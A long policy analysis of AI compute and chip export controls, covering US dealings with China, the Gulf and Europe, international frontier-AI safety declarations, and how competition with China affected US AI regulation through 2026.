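Epoch AI's estimates imply that countries other than the United States and China host about 18% of the AI compute added since 2022. These countries control less than that, because foreigners use much of it. Chinese companies rent about 5% of the world total abroad, by ChinaTalk's count. If none of that is in the United States, Chinese customers use over a quarter of the compute in the rest of the world.

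Most of the figures below are plans that governments and companies announced in 2024 and 2025, so they show intentions better than working capacity.

| Place | Money and compute | Domestic model | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and France | €20 billion for up to five EU "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each; €109 billion of mostly private investment in France | Mistral Large 3 | Independence from American suppliers |
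| United Kingdom | Twentyfold growth in public compute by 2030; the Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia chips | None near the frontier under British ownership | Research, safety testing and adoption |
| United Arab Emirates | A 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with 1 gigawatt for OpenAI and its partners | Falcon, K2 Think | Income and influence as a host and investor |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, built by the state company Humain | ALLaM | AI in Arabic and a new industry after oil |
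| South Korea | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips for government and industry | LG's EXAONE | Korean models close to the world's best |
| Japan | ¥10 trillion for chips and AI by 2030 | Preferred Networks' PLaMo | Chipmaking and industrial AI |
| India | About $1.2 billion and 38,000 subsidised chips | Sarvam-105B | Indian languages and public services |

*Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) describes the French company Mistral as Europe's best hope for a frontier model. Mistral trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. That is a tiny fraction of OpenAI's total compute, though the total covers all of OpenAI's work and not just one training run. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed talk of AGI as a kind of religion.

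South Korea has perhaps the most ambitious target for its models. When the government chose companies to build national models in 2025, it asked them to reach 95% of the performance of the world's best. That goal is demanding, but it implies that the government expects South Korea to follow the leaders.

Some people in these countries want to build AGI or superintelligence, but mostly through American companies. Google DeepMind, which openly aims to build AGI, has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet. Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investor SoftBank, says his goal is artificial superintelligence, and he has put much of his money into OpenAI. The Emirati fund MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Foreign investors and host countries may have some influence over any superintelligence these American companies build, but that would hardly amount to a rival national programme.

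Russia is further behind. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but sanctions have made advanced chips hard for Russia to get, and its two main developers, Sber and Yandex, have models well short of the frontier. Washington's main worry about Russian AI is its use in weapons and propaganda.

Most of these countries are even less likely than China to have a secret programme on the American scale, because they depend on Nvidia chips, whose sales the US government can track and restrict.

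### Suppliers

Several countries matter more for their chips and chipmaking equipment than for their AI models. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory.

Washington needs these countries' cooperation to limit China's chip supply. According to Asia Times (2026), sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China were blocked in 2019, and restrictions on high-end older machines followed in October 2023. China was the target, but American officials had to win over the Dutch government. A supplier country can therefore shape how Washington carries out a policy without being the reason for it.

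### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. It divided the world into three tiers:

- **Close allies.** Eighteen places, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could import advanced chips with few restrictions.
- **Most other countries.** India, Switzerland, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, among many others, faced limits on how much computing power they could import.
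- **Countries under an American arms embargo.** China, Russia and others remained cut off.

The rule measured imports in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second times the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 that is about 1,980 × 8, or roughly 15,800. A typical country in the middle tier could import up to 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

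BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that a company that met strict rules on ownership, staff and cybersecurity could get its own allocation, which did not count against its host country's limit. The rule also put new controls on the trained parameters of certain advanced closed models.

These limits make more sense as an attempt to stop Chinese companies from buying or renting chips through third countries than as a response to Swiss or Polish AI programmes. But BIS also wanted to reduce the risks from the spread of the most advanced models and largest computing clusters. An administration that wanted to keep frontier AI in the United States and allied countries might have adopted some limits even without China. DeepSeek's R1 cannot have caused the rule, because it appeared five days later.

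#### The withdrawal

The Trump administration dropped the AI diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, 48 hours before its main requirements would have applied, according to Kharon, a risk-research firm. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected to the burden on companies and the diplomatic harm of giving dozens of countries "second-tier status". Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from industry, partners and allies.

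Third countries probably influenced this decision, though as unhappy customers rather than competitors in frontier AI. It is hard to say how much their complaints mattered on their own, because chip companies wanted the same outcome and the new administration was already undoing Biden's AI policies.

China remained a target. On the same day, BIS warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips, letting American chips be used to train Chinese models, and selling to buyers who might divert chips. Kharon interpreted this as a narrower focus on China's access.

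The promised replacement took a long time. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* suggested that the replacement might become part of tariff negotiations, which would have let Washington bargain with each country separately. Meanwhile, according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore a rule that the government had disowned but not formally repealed. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a replacement for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March.

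BIS did not formally repeal most of the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, in the same rule that restricted renting chips to Chinese companies. The rule counts anything above 12 million TPP, or only about 760 H100s, as "significant" compute. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked sites, because the rule counts those together.

BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule's licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries had the same purpose. Morrison Foerster attributes them to the risk of diversion, which has little to do with what those countries are building.

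Fear of Chinese access therefore explains most of the November rule's content, but domestic politics may explain its timing. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

### Selling the American package

The Trump administration wants other countries to buy American AI, but also wants to keep it from China. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support groups of companies that would export chips, data centres, models, security and applications as a complete package. His AI Action Plan argued that countries unable to buy American technology would turn to rivals. The aim is to gain market share, so a foreign country building a data centre with American equipment counts as a success.

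#### The Gulf deals

The largest deals are in the Gulf. On 15 May 2025, two days after the administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, Trump and the UAE's president announced the Abu Dhabi campus. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. That annual limit was at least ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a typical middle-tier country over three years, though approved companies could have imported more. Approvals were slower and smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each for Humain and the Emirati company G42.

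The UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia $600 billion. The Gulf governments also had land, energy and the money to buy chips in huge quantities. These attractions would have existed without any Chinese AI programme, and they help explain why the UAE got better terms than many countries with weaker links to China.

China affected the terms of US AI deals with the Gulf. The Emirati company G42 had used Huawei equipment, and it agreed to cut its Chinese ties before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. David Sacks defended later deals by arguing that the Gulf would otherwise turn to China.

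For chips, that threat was exaggerated. A 5-gigawatt campus that used as much power per H100-equivalent as Huawei's site in Horinger would run about 2.4 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly three times Huawei's expected output for 2026, and Chinese companies are already waiting for chips. Huawei could sell the Gulf some systems, but it could not equip the whole campus without abandoning its customers at home.

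The argument is stronger for models, because anyone can download the best Chinese ones. Developers in Abu Dhabi built K2 Think on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A government can buy American chips and still rely on Chinese models, so selling more chips does not guarantee a market for the rest of the American package.

#### China's partnerships with 28 countries

China is competing for the same countries. It formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to Asia Times. Chinese state media and commentators said these partnerships helped frighten Washington into seeking talks on AI, and Reuters reported the plan for those talks four days later.

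The dates do not support the claim that the partnerships prompted the talks between Trump and Xi on AI. Trump said that the two had already discussed AI in Beijing in May and would do so again, so the partnerships may at most have made the talks seem more urgent. The partnerships cannot have caused the American export programme, which began a year earlier, though they could give Washington a reason to expand it. The number of partnerships is also a poor measure of Chinese influence, because a country can sign an agreement with China and still buy chips from Nvidia.

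US policy towards third countries combines commercial motives with fear of China, in a balance that varies by country. Licences for chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand would have little purpose if Washington were not worried about Chinese companies getting chips there. The Gulf deals might well have happened without that worry, although probably with fewer conditions. Even officials who cared only about limiting Chinese influence would have to show that withholding chips reduces it. In some countries, withholding them might increase it, so the same fear can support both tight controls and generous sales.

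### Pressure over European rules

The EU's AI Act sets rules for companies that sell AI in Europe, with stricter ones for developers of the most powerful models. The Digital Markets Act limits how the largest technology companies treat competitors, and the Digital Services Act governs online platforms. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* describes all three as obstacles for American companies trying to dominate markets abroad.

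The Trump administration has used speeches, tariffs and access to technology to oppose these rules:

- In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.
- In August 2025 Trump threatened countries that had digital taxes or regulations with tariffs and limits on their access to American chips.
- In December 2025 the US Trade Representative named Mistral among European companies that could face retaliation for EU rules.

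When Washington threatened Mistral, Europe's leading AI developer, it treated the company as a way to pressure the EU, alongside businesses such as Spotify and DHL, rather than as a dangerous competitor in a race to superintelligence.

Of the three examples, this one most clearly shows foreign governments driving US policy, because American officials are responding directly to European laws. China plays a smaller part. Vance warned in Paris against partnerships with authoritarian governments, but American companies would object to European fines even if China had no AI industry. Restricting chip exports to an ally over its digital rules is also hard to reconcile with the argument that allies must use American technology so that they don't buy it from China.

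China matters more to the terms on which Europe buys American chips. In a joint statement in August 2025, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion worth of these chips for its computing centres. It also agreed to work on security standards to stop the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".

In May 2026 the European Parliament agreed to weaken and delay EU AI rules. Axios linked the decision to Europe's wish to attract start-ups and use the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. American pressure may have contributed, but European companies had also been asking for a delay.

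### What these governments said about slowing down

When Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for leading companies to slow down, European officials mostly refused. Loeve and colleagues reported that the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, saw the call as a self-interested attempt to make "everyone behind them slow down". Germany's digital ministry said that stopping AI development was unrealistic because Europe needed its own technology. Mistral accused some leading companies of using the moment to protect their market position.

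In *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, Hsiao (2026) summarised the European position as a refusal to halt AI, although Amodei had asked for less than a halt. Whether a slowdown would hurt Europe depends on its design. A limit only on models beyond today's frontier would give Mistral time to catch up, but one that slowed every developer equally would keep it behind. Ben Brooks of the German start-up Black Forest Labs feared that arbitrary thresholds would lock in the gap between large laboratories and newcomers.

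These objections resemble the American race argument, except that Europeans want to catch up rather than keep a lead, and their main worry is dependence on the United States.

The European Commission wanted safety rules without a slowdown. The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* quoted a spokesperson who supported innovation but said companies must prove their services are safe to operate in the EU. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen thought European rules could shape the AI race. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported a mixed reaction from members of the European Parliament. Sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are based outside the EU.

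#### The call for control

On 21 September, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore and the UAE, but not the United States or China. By the next day, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) put the number of countries at 21.

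Germany signed the statement days after its digital ministry rejected a halt. The two positions are compatible because the statement does not call for a slowdown. But an institution of this kind could make a later slowdown easier to agree on and enforce.

#### The Paris Call

France hosted another agreement, the Paris Call, on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It listed nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not the Japanese company Sakana AI, which had been on the Canadian list.

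The signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models, shared warnings about serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Developers also committed to mechanisms that can shut down their models, even during training and internal use. Canada's version called for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also included verification.

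These commitments would help a company pause a dangerous project, but they do not specify when it must. Developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed. Three large American companies did, but Google, Meta and xAI did not, so even full compliance by the signatories would have left several leading developers free to continue as before.

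## Did Chinese progress cause the chip controls and their later loosening?

Fear of China drove the original chip controls, but progress in Chinese AI did not, because the United States imposed them before China had a model that rivalled the best American ones. Since 2025 Washington has alternately loosened and tightened the controls. Trade talks, lobbying and a scandal at Nvidia explain most of those changes better than Chinese developers' progress does.

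### What the October 2022 controls banned

On 7 October 2022 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, began requiring licences, most of which it intended to refuse, for several kinds of export to China:

- the fastest AI chips
- parts for supercomputers
- tools for factories that make advanced processors or memory
- help from American citizens and residents to those factories

A chip needed a licence if it met two thresholds. Its total processing performance (TPP), which BIS later used in the Diffusion Rule, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI, performed 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gave it a TPP of 624 × 8, or 4,992. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so BIS had set the thresholds just low enough to cover it.

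BIS gave mainly military reasons for the 2022 controls. It said China was using advanced chips to develop weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason three weeks earlier. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips but now needed "as large of a lead as possible".

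### Who prepared them

Transformer, relying on a *WIRED* report, traces the key work on the chip controls to a few people whose careers overlapped at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked for the National Security Commission on AI, which recommended tighter controls on chipmaking tools in 2021. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers.

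These careers suggest that worries about very powerful AI influenced the controls from the start. But they are weak evidence of how much those worries mattered, because the first Trump administration wanted to hold back Chinese chipmaking before AGI was a common subject in Washington. Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, told the Senate that the administration had restricted exports to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and had urged the Dutch to keep their best chipmaking machines from China.

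### Did China cause the controls?

The controls came a month before ChatGPT and more than two years before DeepSeek's R1, so neither product can have prompted them. Officials were acting on what they expected China to do. They knew that China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030, that its military wanted to use AI, and that it would need foreign chips to do so.

China still counts as a driver, because the United States would have had little reason to write such rules without a powerful rival that depended on American chips. Some officials had worried about the misuse of advanced AI in general and might have wanted limits on chip sales anyway, but probably not a ban aimed at one country. China's declared ambition and expected military power drove the controls. The controls are not evidence that China was racing to AGI, or that American officials thought AGI was close.

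Beliefs about AGI became more important after ChatGPT. Transformer describes how the ideas spread among Biden's advisers that AGI would come soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. By January 2025, senior officials were telling Axios that they had calculated every move to keep China from building AGI first.

### The tightening of 2023 and 2024

To stay within the 2022 rule, Nvidia sold China the A800, a version of the A100 that was just as fast at arithmetic but whose links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. In October 2023 BIS dropped the threshold for link speed and added one for computing power relative to chip size, which brought both the A800 and the H800, a similar version of the H100, under the controls.

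This tightening responded to an American company's product design, not to a Chinese advance in AI. Chinese models were falling further behind at the time, since none matched GPT-4 until May 2024. The next round, in December 2024, covered high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools. Chinese progress is a more plausible cause of that round, but the progress was in chipmaking, by Huawei and its suppliers.

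### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia then designed the H20, which had fast memory but a TPP of only about 2,400. On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing a risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers.

A Chinese model is more likely to have caused this decision than any of the other decisions on chips. R1 had appeared less than three months earlier. It was a reasoning model, which uses a lot of computing power to answer each question, and the H20 was well suited to that work. Phenomenal World notes that the House Select Committee on China had also been investigating how DeepSeek got its chips, and concluded that the company had obtained restricted ones through Singapore. But the US and China were raising tariffs on each other in the same weeks, so officials may also have wanted something to bargain with.

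The ban lasted about three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied Trump, and in July the administration said it would allow sales again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chips had been part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

No development in Chinese AI between April and July had made the H20 less useful to China. Former officials from Trump's first term were among those who wrote to Lutnick calling the reversal a "strategic misstep", according to Phenomenal World.

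### The H200 and the impasse of 2026

In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the H20, which his administration had blocked eight months earlier. Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell generation, stayed off limits.

The Commerce Department began considering H200 applications individually in January 2026. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

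Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then became the main obstacle. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reported in May that Chinese restrictions on purchases had kept any H200s from arriving. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more companies had licences but deliveries were still negligible.

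The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. If all ten buyers had the same allowance, they could have bought up to a million H200s, with more total computing power than all the chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026.

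AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies received far fewer, about 10,000 each, while the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong still needed Beijing's permission. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She did not say why, or whether sales would resume.

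Nvidia, not the Commerce Department, announced this halt, so a future administration or a new Nvidia chief executive could restart sales without a rule change, provided Beijing let the chips in.

| Date | Decision | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad ban on advanced chips and tools | A US commission had warned of China's AI plans |
| October 2023 | Ban extended to the A800 and H800 | Nvidia had designed chips to fit under the limits |
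| December 2024 | Limits on memory and more tools | Huawei was making more AI chips |
| April 2025 | H20 blocked | DeepSeek had released R1; a tariff war had begun |
| July 2025 | H20 allowed | Huang had lobbied Trump; talks on rare earths were under way |
| December 2025 | H200 allowed | Trump had met Xi; Huang had lobbied again |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad | Huang had resigned over a scandal |

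### Deny or sell?

Supporters of the ban and supporters of the sales both say that their policy would keep the United States ahead of China.

Anthropic and several former Biden officials want to deny China the chips. They think compute largely determines who builds the best models, and that a lead in compute grows over time. Anthropic estimates that the United States could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation. It also thinks a large lead would make AI safer, since companies in a close race would be under pressure to skip precautions.

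David Sacks, Lutnick and Nvidia have argued for selling chips to China. They expect a ban to push Chinese customers towards Huawei, which would improve its chips and compete with Nvidia around the world. Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough that its developers would get "addicted" to American technology. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States.

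#### Would China buy the chips?

Selling chips to China can make it dependent only if it buys them. Chinese companies clearly want American chips. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, called the effect of supplying them "huge, really huge". But the Chinese government has repeatedly held purchases back. Phenomenal World reports that officials told developers to avoid the H20 after Lutnick's remark about addiction, and that the internet regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia chips. The delays over the H200 followed.

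Beijing may have doubted that Washington would keep supplying the chips, with good reason after the April 2025 ban. In any case, Chinese officials decide how dependent China becomes, and they have made self-sufficiency a national goal. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed the absence of chip controls from the May summit partly to Beijing feeling less urgency about getting them lifted.

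#### Would sales hold back Huawei?

The argument for selling also depends on Nvidia taking customers from Chinese chipmakers. At present it would take few, because Huawei and SMIC cannot meet existing demand. Huawei would probably sell everything it made even if Nvidia could sell to China. Its expected output nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026, even though Chinese companies had bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s.

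The same shortage weakens the claim that a ban makes Huawei grow faster, at least for now. Anthropic adds that China's main programmes to build a chip industry began years before the 2022 controls. But the case for selling chips to China is stronger over ten years than over two, because guaranteed customers could lead Chinese companies to invest more in factories, software and memory.

#### Has denial worked?

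DeepSeek said it trained R1 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so R1's success is partly evidence that the first controls were too loose. Phenomenal World omits this possibility when it argues that R1 discredited the controls. It considers only the cases where DeepSeek had no American chips, and so did not need them, or had smuggled ones, which would mean the ban had failed.

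Supporters of denial sometimes overstate their case too. Chhabra told senators that American companies produced far more AI chips than China, "likely by two orders of magnitude". He cited testimony from the Commerce Department, which had badly underestimated Huawei's output. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025. A hundred times that would be 80 million, and Nvidia is expected to make about 6 million in 2026. The United States still has an enormous advantage in total computing power, but it comes largely from faster chips.

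The argument for denial is also hard to disprove, because its supporters credit the controls when Chinese models fall behind and blame loopholes when the models catch up. The limits on foreign rentals that took effect in November 2026 offer a fairer test. If BIS enforces them well and Chinese models stay four to eight months behind through 2027 and 2028, compute will have mattered less than Anthropic believes.

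On present evidence, refusing to sell chips to China is the better policy if the main aim is to slow China's best models over the next few years. Sales give Chinese developers computing power immediately, and Beijing is determined to avoid the dependence on US chips that sales are meant to create.

### What explains the reversals?

China's ambitions did not change between April and July 2025, so something else must explain why Washington banned a chip and then allowed it.

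Trade is the clearest reason for the loosening. Lutnick linked H20 sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets, and the H200 decision followed a US-China summit. The administration also avoided other measures that might upset Beijing. CSIS reports that in December 2025 it paused planned sanctions over a Chinese hacking campaign amid concern for the trade deal. BIS added no one to its export blacklist between October 2025 and July 2026, the longest gap since 2008 (S&P Global, 2026). Trump himself suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to avoid a "blow up" with China (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

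China therefore influenced the loosening through its rare earths rather than its AI. A country with the same minerals and no AI companies would have had similar power to extract concessions, though it would have had less use for chips.

Nvidia's revenue also mattered. Huang lobbied for months before both decisions to allow sales. In November 2026 The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. But Nvidia had wanted to sell to China under Biden too, so its lobbying explains the change only in combination with a more receptive president. Government income was probably a minor motive. Even if the 25% tariff applied to the full price, the chips sold in the quarter to October would have raised only about $600 million.

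Beliefs about AGI help explain why the two administrations responded differently to the same lobbying. Someone who expects AGI within a few years will not give up computing power today to gain market share in 2035. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser under Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had effectively been proven wrong. An official who believes that would see Nvidia's market share as more important than the computing power given up.

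A simpler explanation, which some evidence supports, is that Washington tightens the controls when China catches up and relaxes them when China falls back. It blocked the H20 soon after R1, allowed the H200 when Chinese models were about eight months behind, and restricted rentals after the gap had narrowed again. But it also tightened the controls in 2023, when the gap was wide. Sacks also defended sales while saying China was only three to six months behind, which on this explanation should have made him more cautious.

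The November 2026 rule came at an awkward time for trade, just as Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. It followed Huang's resignation over his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, the company suspected of diverting chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for acting late, and BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chinese companies had been renting American chips abroad for years, which supports the view that the scandal determined the rule's timing.

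Officials can defend selling the H200 while withholding Blackwell chips as a single strategy of selling China good chips but never the best. Switching between allowing and banning sales undermines that strategy, because China will not come to depend on a supplier that may cut it off, and every period of sales lets Chinese companies stock up before the next ban.

### Bills in Congress

Many members of Congress want to limit the president's freedom to make such deals. The House has passed a bill from Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access. Tang describes Senate proposals that would let Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China, require the Commerce Department to track chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking tools.

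The bill on licences would have the largest effect, because it would make chips harder to use in trade talks. The remote access bill has become less urgent since November, but it could still matter in court. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had long advised companies that using software remotely did not count as an export, and that the bill implies BIS needs new powers.

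### From chips to models

In June 2026 a Commerce Department order applied export controls to finished AI models for the first time. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, Goldstein mentioned the order as one of several signs that Anthropic's models had become central to national security.

Anthropic had released two versions of the same system on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 was for selected organisations. Three days later Lutnick wrote to tell the company it needed a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* explains that the requirement covered people inside the United States too, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company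 could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require licences when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. An essay in the Harvard Law Review called it odd that Lutnick cited the second power but applied the restrictions to foreigners from every country, without explaining which military uses he feared.

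#### Was China the reason?

People involved gave different accounts of the order:

- Sacks said that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it.
- Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.
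- Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited an unnamed source who said that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised this in their discussions.
- Kessler told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said that it had not gone through a review by other departments, and that none was required.

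The jailbreak was probably the main reason for the order, because the government lifted the order once Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. By then, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised to give the government early access to future models and to report malicious activity, which would help against any hackers, not only Chinese ones.

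The order was also poorly designed for keeping the models from China. Anthropic already barred users in China, and since September 2025 it had also barred majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based. A Chinese group using a false identity would have ignored a licence requirement just as it ignored Anthropic's terms. The order kept out lawful users in allied countries, and a customer with employees in Canada sued. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the order a "standardless export letter" based on disputed facts and personal conflicts.

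While the order was in force, Chinese companies held American licences to buy H200s, which they could use to train their own models. An administration that mainly wanted to slow Chinese AI is unlikely to have let Alibaba buy the chips while cutting off a Canadian office from Fable 5. These decisions make more sense if officials saw the models as an immediate cyber danger and the chips as a trade issue.

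Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again. Kessler told lawmakers that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The government had kept one of the most capable American models off the market for 18 days, although its officials often argue that competition with China rules out such restrictions.

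## Has competition with China held back AI regulation in the United States?

The argument that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI has helped delay and weaken federal AI rules, though usually alongside other reasons that might have been enough on their own. It has had less effect in the states. California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws on frontier AI since 2025, although companies and White House advisers warned that state rules would help China.

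### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

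OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener that mentioned China only once, where it argued that federal rules would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China". This was an argument about who should regulate AI, and OpenAI also praised Biden's executive order in the letter. The company seemed at least as worried about California's economy. It quoted Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state.

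Business groups did not mention China in their arguments against California's SB 1047. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) objected that the bill would duplicate federal work and deter small companies from using open-source models. After the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have endangered the state's position as a global centre of innovation (CalChamber, 2024).

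Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also thought it was too strict on large models doing basic tasks. He did not mention China, and he accepted that a California-only approach might well be warranted.

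Newsom's public letter on the veto doesn't mention China, which suggests that China mattered little to him. He may have had reasons he left out, but mentioning China would have made the veto easier to defend, with little downside. He and the bill's opponents were probably more concerned about AI companies leaving California.

### The repeal of Biden's order

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government (Defense One, 2024). Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, and David Sacks soon cited R1 to defend the repeal. According to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, Sacks complained that Biden had restrained American companies without asking whether China would restrain its own.

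Trump first promised to repeal the order soon after Biden signed it, long before R1 appeared. The Republican platform of July 2024 included the promise, as Fortune (2024) reported. In it, the party said that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", in a passage that did not mention China.

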